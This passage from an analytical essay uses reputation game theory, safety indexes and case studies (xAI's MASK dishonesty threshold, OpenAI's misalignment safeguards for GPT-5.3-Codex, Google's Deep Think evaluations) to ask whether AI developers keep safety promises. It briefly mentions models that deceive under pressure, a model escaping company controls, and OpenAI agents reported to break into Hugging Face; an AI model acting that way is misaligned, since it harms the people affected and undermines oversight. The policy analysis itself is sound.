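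A company's silence is stronger evidence about some promises than others. A reward for reporting flaws is useless if nobody hears of it, so a company that offers one will almost always advertise it. A company that watches its staff for spies may prefer not to mention it. Suppose you start by thinking there is a 50% chance that a company has each programme. If nine in ten companies that offer rewards advertise them, silence lowers the chance that this company offers one to 9%. If only one in five companies with a programme against spies mentions it, silence lowers the chance of that programme to just 44%. On this reasoning, the average of 34% for third-party reporting is stronger evidence of poor conduct than the 17% for weight security.

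A high score doesn't rule out bad conduct either. OpenAI scored 83% for a period that includes the ten months when, by Kahn's account, it was refusing chips to the Superalignment team. It even got the point for advancing safety research. The method could not have detected the refusals, because the 20% pledge was not one of the eight commitments, and Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks so that each company would control its own score.

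### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, the fourth and most recent edition, covers nine companies. It draws on press reports, benchmark results and a survey as well as the companies' own documents, with a cut-off of 3 June. The institute's staff sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

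| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B− | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B− | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
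| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D− | F | No |

The scores use the American scale, on which a C is worth 2.0 and an A 4.0. No company got higher than a C+ overall. OpenAI's grade is a C in the scorecard but a C+ in one sentence of the text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best grades for sharing information and their worst for "existential safety", which means preparation for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities and escape human control.

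The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also lists Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as non-respondents. Companies with good practices may be more willing to describe them. But answering also helps a company's grade directly, because it gives the experts more to credit and is itself one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The grades therefore partly measure agreement with a political position, which a company with excellent safeguards could reject.

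The survey reveals more about companies' internal practices than public documents do, but it relies on the companies' own answers. When asked how far they had implemented their frameworks, OpenAI said implementation was in progress, Anthropic and Meta said theirs were substantially implemented, and Google DeepMind said its framework was fully implemented. An outsider can't tell whether Google DeepMind had done more than OpenAI or judged itself less strictly. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also says that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights because they rarely disclose it.

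The index's firmest finding about broken or weakened promises rests on public documents. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Readers may disagree about how serious each change is, but they can check the wording without trusting the institute or the companies.

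### If only publication is visible

A developer with two weeks of staff time left before a release might have to choose between running more tests and writing a fuller system card. Readers will see the card, but few will notice a skipped test. More tests could also turn up a problem that delays the release. A developer that cares only about its reputation will therefore write the card. The result may be a well-documented model with mediocre safeguards, which would score well on an index that counts documents.

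Some audiences might still learn a lot from which developers publish and which don't. Suppose customers know that four developers tested their models for one, two, three and four weeks, but not which developer tested for how long. If none of them publishes, customers assume two and a half weeks for each. The developers that tested for three and four weeks then gain by publishing their figures. Customers now assume that the other two averaged a week and a half, so the one that tested for two weeks publishes too, and customers can infer that the last one tested for one week. Every developer's conduct can therefore become known without a rule requiring disclosure.

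This argument works only if customers notice when a developer publishes nothing, customers believe what developers do publish, and publishing doesn't otherwise harm the developers. These conditions may hold fairly well for a test that outsiders could repeat on the released model. They do not hold for the security of model weights, where publishing helps thieves, or for a team's share of the company's chips, which no customer can check. The argument is therefore least useful for the promises that are hardest to observe.

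Publishing also gives critics more to find. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished testing its model only after a period of broad use by its own staff. The index now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand, and it makes no such recommendation to Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Similarly, its reviewers could complain about Anthropic's "retreat" because Anthropic had published a detailed pledge and later weakened it. DeepSeek and Mistral have never published a framework, so reviewers could not criticize them for weakening a pause pledge in one.

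Silent companies do not benefit from this in the index. Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework, a B−, and DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. Anyone who chooses a supplier or an employer by these grades therefore gives developers a reason to disclose. Someone who only follows the news may get the opposite impression, because Axios put the retreat from safety pledges in its headline, and that criticism can only apply to companies that made pledges.

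Developers show little sign of seeing much benefit in disclosing more. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they reveal about areas such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had changed the criteria and added several companies, including xAI, so the fall may overstate how much less the companies already in the index now reveal.

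## How does unclear evidence weaken the incentive?

Outsiders can often see part of what an AI developer did but can't tell whether it kept its commitment. If customers leave whenever a system card gives little detail, they will sometimes leave a developer that kept its promise, but if they never leave, a developer can skip promised tests without losing customers.

### Punishing the innocent

In the trust game, a trusted developer earns 2 per release if it keeps its promise and 3 if it cuts the safeguard, while an untrusted developer earns at most 1. Suppose the audience never learns directly what the developer did, but reads a report after each release. The report is bad 10% of the time if the developer kept its promise and 50% of the time if it didn't. A bad report is therefore five times as likely after a breach as after a kept promise, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 5.

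Cutting the safeguard gains the developer 1 immediately and raises the chance of a bad report by 40 percentage points. To deter it, the audience must respond to a bad report in a way that costs the developer at least 1/0.4, or 2.5, in today's value. But a developer that keeps its promise still gets a bad report after one release in ten, so it loses an average of 0.25 per release to punishment it did not deserve. The best it can do is therefore 1.75 per release instead of 2. For other error rates, the same steps give

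best average payoff = 2 − 1/(likelihood ratio − 1).

The developer also has to be more patient. The audience's harshest response is to stop trusting it forever, which lowers its payoff by 0.75 in every later release. The discounted total of these losses, (δ / (1 − δ)) × 0.75, reaches 2.5 only if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.77, compared with 0.5 when the audience saw every breach.

| Bad reports if the promise is kept | Bad reports if the safeguard is cut | Likelihood ratio | Best average payoff | Discount factor needed |
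|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Unlimited | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 50% | 10 | 1.89 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 | 1.75 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 1.33 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 50% | 2 | 1 | None is enough |

With the error rates in the last row, a bad report has to set the developer back by 4, and an honest developer gets one after a quarter of its releases, so it loses an average of 1 per release, which is all it gains from being trusted. More patience does not help, because it makes a long punishment more severe without making an honest developer less likely to be punished. At a likelihood ratio of 2 or less, a developer that would like to keep its word therefore does no better than one that never made a promise.

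Temporary distrust is enough to deter a very patient developer from cutting safeguards. If δ is 0.9 and bad reports come at the original rates of 10% and 50%, the audience can deter cutting by withholding trust for five releases after each bad report. The developer then gets an average of ten releases with trust, followed by five without. It is distrusted for a third of its releases, even though it never cuts a safeguard while it is trusted. The audience is right to distrust it during those five releases, because a developer with no trust to protect may as well cut.

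Green and Porter described this kind of waste in a 1984 theory of cartels. When the market price falls, the members of a cartel cannot tell whether one of them has secretly sold too much or customers are buying less. They have to start a price war either way, because otherwise every member would cheat. In 1994, Fudenberg and Levine worked out the limit for a long-run player who faces short-run players. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) applies it to a game with the same payoffs used here. The limit holds whatever rule the audience follows, so the audience cannot escape it by, for example, waiting for three bad reports before it responds.

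### Why a good reputation fades

The limit of 1.75 applies when the audience knows that the developer is the ordinary type. If the audience thinks the developer may be the committed type, the developer can build a reputation despite the noise, though more slowly. Suppose the audience starts with a 10% belief that the developer is committed and expects an ordinary developer to cut. Without noise, one kept promise would make the audience certain that the developer is committed. With noise, each good report multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so the developer needs four in a row to raise the belief to 54%. A bad report then lowers it to 19%, and it takes three more good ones to get back above 50%.

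Cripps and his co-authors recount a 1992 result by Fudenberg and Levine that a sufficiently patient developer earns close to 2 per release in every equilibrium, more than the 1.75 it could get if the audience knew its type. When the audience is unsure of the type, it no longer has to punish an honest developer to keep it honest. It only has to learn from the reports, and over time an honest developer's reports look like those of a committed one.

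But Cripps and colleagues proved that an ordinary developer cannot keep such a reputation forever. Once the audience is nearly sure that the developer is committed, a single report hardly changes its mind. If the audience is 99% sure, a bad report lowers that to 95%, and it trusts the developer at either level. An ordinary developer can therefore cut a safeguard now and then with almost no harm to its reputation. But repeated cuts raise the share of bad reports above the 10% that a committed developer would get, and in the long run the audience works out which type it faces. If the audience saw every action, the first cut would reveal the developer's type, so the developer would have a strong reason never to make it.

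The theorem gives no date by which the reputation must end, so it may matter little to anyone planning for the next few years. It also assumes that a developer's type never changes. Real companies replace their chief executives and get new owners, which makes the audience uncertain again about the company's type. Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of lasting reputations should include some source of renewed uncertainty like this. A new chief executive can then gain by showing that the company still keeps its promises, even if everyone had made up their minds about the previous one.

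### Waiting for a rare accident

Many safeguards that AI developers promise are meant to prevent accidents that would be rare even without them. Suppose that cutting a safeguard raises the chance of a visible accident from 1% to 2% per year. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer has cut it learns almost nothing from a year without an accident, because such a year is 98% likely if the developer cut the safeguard and 99% likely if it didn't. It would take about 216 years without an accident to bring the observer's estimate down to 10%, because the odds have to fall from 1:1 to 1:9 and each such year multiplies them by 0.98/0.99. Even a developer that kept the safeguard would have only an 11% chance of going that long without an accident.

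Three clean years, about as long as Anthropic has had its Responsible Scaling Policy, would lower the observer's belief from 50% to 49%.

An accident isn't very informative either. It is twice as likely if the developer cut the safeguard, so an observer who was 50% sure that the developer had cut it becomes 67% sure. This likelihood ratio of 2 is also the point at which reputation can no longer deter the developer in the trust game, so the developer would cut the safeguard however patient it was.

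A better ratio helps less when accidents remain rare. If cutting the safeguard raised the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 5%, the ratio would be 5 and the developer could average 1.75, as before. But the chance would rise by only 4 percentage points instead of 40, so the developer would have to lose 25 after each accident instead of 2.5, and would need a discount factor of about 0.97 per year. Few companies in a fast-changing industry are likely to be that patient.

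An observer can learn much more from minor incidents, because they happen more often. If the yearly chance of one is 10% with the safeguard and 50% without it, four years without an incident are enough to lower the observer's belief that the safeguard is missing from 50% to below 10%. An investigation can also turn an accident into strong evidence by establishing whether the safeguard was in place. But investigators can only do this if they know what the developer had promised, and in three recent disputes people disagreed partly about that.

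### xAI and the dishonesty threshold

In August 2025 xAI published a safety framework with an unusually precise promise to deploy a model only if it had "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it appears to believe. Zach Stein-Perlman of the watchdog AI Lab Watch quotes the clause in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

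A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. Its model card gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. Stein-Perlman accused the company of violating its framework without directly acknowledging the violation. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, published in the technology publication The Information, took the same view.

xAI had given its answer in the card itself. It did not expect many people to use the model as a general-purpose assistant, so it concluded that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". But the clause that Stein-Perlman quotes contains no exception for coding models. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) also undercuts the excuse, because it explains that the company ran most of the same tests as for its chat model, Grok 4, precisely because customers could use the new model for general chat.

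This is about as clear as evidence of a breach gets. xAI set a numerical limit, reported a result above it and released the model. An audience could learn a lot from this about whether xAI would keep an inconvenient promise, but less about danger. Stein-Perlman argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe.

Even a precise threshold left xAI some choice, because the clause as quoted does not specify whether the model should reason before answering. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for a later xAI model, lists a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without, so the same model passes or fails depending on the setting. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports that Grok 4.1 Thinking later came in just under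 the threshold, at 49%. That result may reflect real improvement, or xAI may have learned to aim for the threshold.

### OpenAI and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and, for the first time, treated a model as having "High" cyber capability. A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the risks of each capability and the corresponding safeguards. For High cyber capability, it calls for safeguards against misalignment if the company deploys the model internally at large scale. These are precautions against a model that works against the people running it, such as monitors that review its actions or limits on its internet access.

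OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows that the company was already monitoring its staff's use of the model. But the monitoring checked the model's actions only after they happened, and OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring did not protect against harm in the way a formal report on internal safeguards would require.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards it had promised. OpenAI had already written in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson said that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's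 claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

The framework contains some support for OpenAI's reading. The column on risks introduces the danger of a model escaping the company's controls with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". A separate table includes a proposed report on misalignment safeguards for any model with both long-range autonomy and a High capability.

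But the column on safeguards contains no such condition. An appendix also lists a lack of autonomy as one way to show that a model is safe enough, with evaluations of long-range autonomy as the evidence. On that reading, OpenAI could argue that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, but it had to show this with tests. OpenAI admits in the model's system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

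There were also signs that the model might be fairly autonomous. OpenAI wrote that the results of its simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI applied its cyber safeguards because it could not rule out dangerous cyber skills. It did not apply the misalignment safeguards, even though it could not firmly rule out autonomy.

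The accusers probably have the better reading of the text, but it was ambiguous from the start. When the framework came out in April 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, and that the framework was unclear about whether long-range autonomy was the crucial condition. He is a severe critic of OpenAI and had no reason to give it an excuse. OpenAI had promised "clearer operational guidance" when it announced the framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

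The timing of OpenAI's clarification is weaker evidence of bad faith than it may look. A company that wanted to avoid an expensive safeguard would find an ambiguity when the safeguard came due, but an honest company might too, because nobody had needed to apply the clause before. Publishing the clarification before the release and waiting for objections, as the Midas Project argued OpenAI should have done, would have been easier for an honest company than for an evasive one.

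The question came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts doubted whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards. Because observers could not agree in February on what OpenAI was obliged to do, they were poorly placed to judge in July whether it had done it.

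### Google and the upgraded Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models spend longer reasoning before they answer. On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgraded version for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

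The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson first answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety tests and that they showed the model was safe enough to release. A week after the upgrade, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which would make Google's first answer misleading. The timing is consistent with this inference but does not prove it.

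Google could argue in its defense that letting a model think for longer does not update the model, or that a higher score on puzzles has little to do with the risks its framework covers. It could also rely on its second answer, since the words Gallagher quotes require Google to run evaluations but not to publish them. If Google ran them, it may have kept its promise in full.

The first of these defences is hard to reconcile with Google's earlier practice, since the company published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for an earlier version of the mode. Google DeepMind's dated list, *Model cards*, has no entries for Deep Think or any other model between Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026. But the missing card is weak evidence of a broken promise. Google would have published no Deep Think card in February if it had skipped the evaluations,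 but it might also have published none if it had run them and kept the results to itself.

Outsiders can therefore learn less from this case than from the other two. xAI's critics only had to compare two numbers, and OpenAI's critics could at least base their argument on a published text and the company's own description of its conduct. Google's critics would need to see evaluations that may not exist, and then agree with Google on what "meaningful" and "material" mean.

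### Why write a vague promise?

Vague wording makes a bad report less informative in two ways. Critics will accuse some developers that kept their promise as they honestly understood it, and some developers that broke theirs will persuade people that they didn't. Suppose the first effect raises the rate of bad reports about honest developers from 10% to 20%, and the second lowers the rate for developers that broke their promise from 50% to 40%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 5 to 2, the best average payoff from keeping the promise falls from 1.75 to 1, and reputation no longer deters any developer from breaking it.

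If the audience understood all this, a developer would lose by being vague, because people would trust a vague promise less from the start. A developer gains from vagueness when people trust a vague promise about as much as a clear one. Presumably few customers read the tables in a frontier safety framework, and a newspaper report that a company has promised to hold back dangerous models sounds the same whether or not the conditions are clear. The developer then earns 2 per release while the promise costs little to keep, and can adopt the convenient reading and earn 3 when keeping it becomes expensive.

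A developer that fully intends to keep its promise gains less from wording it can later interpret in its own favor, and it risks more false accusations if its wording is loose. A vague clause is therefore some evidence that the developer is not fully committed. If ordinary developers are twice as likely as committed ones to write a vague clause, seeing one should lower an observer's estimate of the chance that the developer is committed from 10% to about 5%. This drop is modest, and it should be smaller still where even a committed developer could not have written anything clearer.

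That last condition often holds. Nobody had a robust test for long-range autonomy when OpenAI wrote its framework, so a numerical threshold would have been largely guesswork. xAI did choose a number, but according to Stein-Perlman, the test it picked has little to do with the danger. A company that commits to a bad threshold must hold back harmless models or break its word, and it may work on passing the test instead of making its models safer. Gallagher reports a similar argument about legislation from the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but argues that the companies bound by them should not either.

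Unsettled science can excuse a vague threshold, but it explains only part of these disputes. The question of whether OpenAI's safeguards applied to every model with High cyber capability, or only to autonomous ones, was about what OpenAI meant, and one more sentence in April 2025 would have answered it. Google could also have promised to publish its evaluations without defining a "material increase" more precisely. A developer that cannot yet measure a capability can still say in advance what it will do while unsure. In practice, OpenAI applied its cyber safeguards because it could not rule the danger out. If its framework had included the same rule for autonomy, an outsider could have settled the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex by reading the system card.

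## Does a race make reputation worth too little?

An AI developer that keeps a promise it could gain by breaking protects trust it will need for later releases. In a race against other developers, it may doubt that there will be many later releases, and it may gain a great deal by releasing this one early. The trust game can show how strong that doubt or how large that gain must be before the developer does better by breaking its promise.

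### The chance that the race ends

A developer's reputation would stop mattering if a competitor drove it out of business or built a system so far ahead that nobody needed the developer's models. It would also stop mattering if the developer won so decisively that it no longer needed anyone's trust. Multiplying the discount factor δ by the chance that there will be a next round accounts for these possibilities. If δ is 0.95 and the game has a 20% chance of ending after each release, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 today.

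If the audience sees every breach, the developer keeps its promise when this product is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.95, trust survives if the chance of the game ending is at most 47% per release. Suppose instead that the audience sees only noisy reports, which are bad 10% of the time after a kept promise and 50% after a breach. The product then has to be at least 0.77, and trust survives if the chance of the game ending is at most 19% per release.

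Even a 19% chance that the game ends at each release adds up to a 57% chance over a year with four releases, and few companies plan as if that were true. The prospect of the game ending is therefore unlikely to make reputation worth too little by itself, as long as the developer gains little from a breach.

### A prize for the winner

Suppose cutting the safeguard on one release also raises the developer's chance of winning the race by 5 percentage points, and winning is worth 100. A developer that everyone trusted forever would earn 2/(1 − 0.95), or 40, by comparison. The extra chance of winning is worth 5, so the gain from cutting rises from 1 to 6, while the loss is still 1 in each later round. The developer now keeps its promise only if δ times the chance of continuing is at least 6/7, or about 0.86.

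| Evidence | Prize | Product needed | Highest chance of an end per release, at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | No | 0.50 | 47% |
| Noisy | No | 0.77 | 19% |
| Clear | Yes | 0.86 | 10% |
| Noisy | Yes | 0.952 | Trust fails even if the game never ends |

In the last row, a bad report lowers the developer's payoff by at most 0.75 in every later release, a total loss worth at most 14.25 today if the game never ends. Cutting the safeguard makes a bad report 40 percentage points more likely, so the developer gains 6 from cutting it and loses at most 5.7 on average in later releases.

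A race threatens some promises much more than others. Publishing a model card on time hardly affects who wins, so a race gives a developer little reason to publish it late. Holding back a finished model for a year could lower the developer's chance of winning by far more than 5 points. With clear evidence and no chance of an end, a developer with a δ of 0.95 will give up a gain of at most 19 to keep its word. If a delay would lower its chance at the prize by more than 18 points, it will release the model.

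This arithmetic assumes that the winner collects the full 100 whether or not anyone trusts it. But if the prize is a large market, distrustful customers could make it smaller. Suppose the developer has a 30% chance of winning if it keeps its promise and a 35% chance if it doesn't. Breaking the promise then lowers its expected winnings if doing so reduces the prize by more than a seventh.

### Growth makes later rounds worth more

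A growing firm has more to lose later than it has now. Suppose the value of the audience's trust grows by 20% with each release, which roughly doubles it in a year of four releases. A loss of 1 today would be 1.2 at the next release, so growth multiplies the discount factor by 1.2. With clear evidence and the prize of 100, trust then survives a 25% chance that each release is the last, compared with 10% for a firm that isn't growing.

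Klein and Leffler similarly argued that growing sales give a firm more reason to keep its promises, but a race complicates this. An AI developer may expect to grow only if its models stay close to the best, and keeping a promise that delays a model could reduce that growth. Growth gives a developer the most reason to keep a promise when the delay is short enough for customers to wait.

### When everyone knows the last round

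Trust holds up much better when nobody knows which release will be the last. If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each release, the developer expects about ten releases, and at δ = 0.95 it keeps an ordinary promise in all of them. If everyone knows there will be exactly ten, an ordinary developer cuts its safeguards in every release, by the same backward reasoning that led the mechanic to cheat in every round.

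Uncertainty about the developer's type delays this collapse until near the end, as in the chain-store game. Suppose that 10 of 100 developers are committed and 90 are ordinary, and that the audience can't tell them apart. The table shows an equilibrium of the trust game when an ordinary developer cares at least moderately about the next round (δ of 0.5 or more).

| Releases left, including this one | Ordinary developers with a clean record | Ordinary developers that keep this promise | Chance that a developer with a clean record keeps it |
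|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 90 | 90 | 100% |
| 4 | 90 | 70 | 80% |
| 3 | 70 | 30 | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 50% |

The numbers come from working backwards from the last release. All ordinary developers break their promises in that release, so the audience is willing to trust only if at least half of the developers with clean records are committed. This means no more than 20 developers can reach it with a clean record. In the release before, the audience is willing to trust only if at least half of the developers with clean records keep their promises, so up to 40 can reach that one, and up to 80 can reach the one before that. Doubling again would exceed the original 100, so no ordinary developer has to break a promise until four releases remain. During the last three, the audience is indifferent between trusting and not trusting, and it trusts just often enough to make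 ordinary developers willing either to keep or to break their promises.

If only 1 developer in 100 were committed, ordinary developers might cut corners in the last seven releases instead of the last four, however long the game is. A developer with a long clean record could therefore still break its commitments as soon as it sees the end of the game coming. It may see this before anyone else, because it knows what its unreleased models can do, and an audience that still expects dozens of releases would go on trusting it.

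An AI race may not have a last round. Askell and colleagues note that developers may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead of each other, although much of the discussion assumes a definite finish line. They add that very fast progress could make the situation more like a one-shot game, because regulation and liability could be too slow to catch up.

### What formal models of the race predict

Economists and AI researchers have also built models in which developers race for a prize with no audience watching. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works well instead of causing a disaster.

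The teams also feel some "enmity" toward each other. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, as long as it works, while at 1 it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team weighs the higher chance of winning that comes with slightly less safety against the higher chance of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when safety equals the maximum capability divided by (enmity × number of teams), capped at 1. With a maximum capability of 1.5, two teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. The other figures below also come from the paper's formulas.

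| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

More enmity is always worse in this model, and more teams usually are. (If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can help, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking desperate risks.)

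When every team in the model knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader takes only the precautions its lead allows, so a leader with a narrow lead takes few. In 2026, Anthropic made a similar appeal to competition when it weakened its pledge to pause. The model's result is awkward for anyone who wants developers to disclose more, but it concerns disclosure of capabilities, whereas a reputation depends on people learning about safeguards. A system card usually reports both, but a developer could in principle reveal more about its safeguards without telling competitors how far ahead it is.

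*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which two developers choose between safe and unsafe work over many rounds. Safe work costs a little and moves a developer forward by one step, while unsafe work moves it forward by s steps. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Each round brings some income, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize.

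In a short race, the income is negligible compared with the prize. The next table shows each developer's average winnings per round, as a share of what a lone safe winner would get, when s is 1.5 and p is 0.6.

| | Competitor works safely | Competitor works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer works unsafely | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Two safe developers finish together and split the prize, so each gets 0.5. Two unsafe developers also split it and finish 1.5 times as fast, but each has only a 40% chance of avoiding a setback, so each gets 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.3. Each developer does better by working unsafely whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both worked safely.

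Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 1/s. But Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whichever conduct has earned more. If half of the competitors are safe, a safe developer averages 0.25 and an unsafe one averages 0.75 × s × (1 − p), so safe conduct spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, unsafe conduct prevails even though all the developers would do better if all were safe. The basic model counts only setbacks to the developer that took the risk.

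In the model, a developer found to be working unsafely loses only that round's income. Unsafe conduct prevails between the two thresholds even when the chance of being found out is 50% per round, because the developer loses at most 4 each time and the prize for a race of 100 rounds is 10,000. In a race of a million rounds, ordinary income matters more than the prize, and a high chance of being found out keeps unsafe conduct rare. So if AI developers are in a short race, customers who stop buying for a while won't deter them.

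In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by copying each other's last move. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, report that this doesn't make a short race any safer. A developer that starts safely against an unsafe competitor falls half a step behind, and it never closes the gap by copying. The same paper finds that safe developers can do better by slowing unsafe ones down, for example by reporting misconduct to the media, although sanctions can also suppress useful innovation. (Han and co-authors later modelled agreements backed by sanctions.)

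Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, each one keeps racing even though it expects the technology to do it more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe if another firm caused one, so it may as well try to win.

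These models leave out the audience that would respond to a breach, so their results don't show that a reputation is worthless in a race. The winner gets the same prize however it behaved, and no customer, employee or government remembers. If an audience could take away part of an unsafe winner's prize in Han and colleagues' short race, with s at 1.5 and p at 0.6, safe conduct would spread once unsafe winners lost more than 44% of the prize on average. If only half of them were caught, those would have to lose 89%. Some customers might impose a penalty that large on a company that depends on them, but they couldn't impose it on one whose system let it undermine its competitors or seize resources without selling anything, a possibility that Askell and colleagues raise.

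### How people play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a short race in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online. Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid 1.4 more in that round, whatever the other company did.

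From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100, or each got 50 if they tied. A company that won or tied then risked losing everything it had earned. The risk was the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

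The researchers had predicted in advance that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. A separate test of participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. (The researchers added the 10% group later.)

This result also counts against the race models. In a version of the theory with only four simple strategies and a standard setting for how strongly players respond to payoffs, Unsafe play should fall from 98% to 2% between the two groups. Fernández Domingos and Han matched their data best by assuming that people respond only very weakly to payoffs. The rules may partly explain the mismatch. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice turns a tie into a win, raising the prize from 50 to 100 while adding a risk of only 10%, even in the 90% group.

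After these predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so. When the two were level and the participant had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. In the trust game, a developer that commits a breach loses the audience's trust. The participants had no audience, and they tended to respond to a breach by committing one themselves.

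The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe fell by about a quarter with each step of lead, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a participant had played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds rose with lead instead. The researchers also warn that these patterns don't establish causation, since each choice depends on everything that came before.

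The paper lists reputational concerns among the features of real races that its experiment left out, so we can't tell from it whether people would have played more safely if customers had been watching. A chief executive who answers to a board and has years to think may also behave quite differently from an online participant playing for a small sum.

### How language models play it

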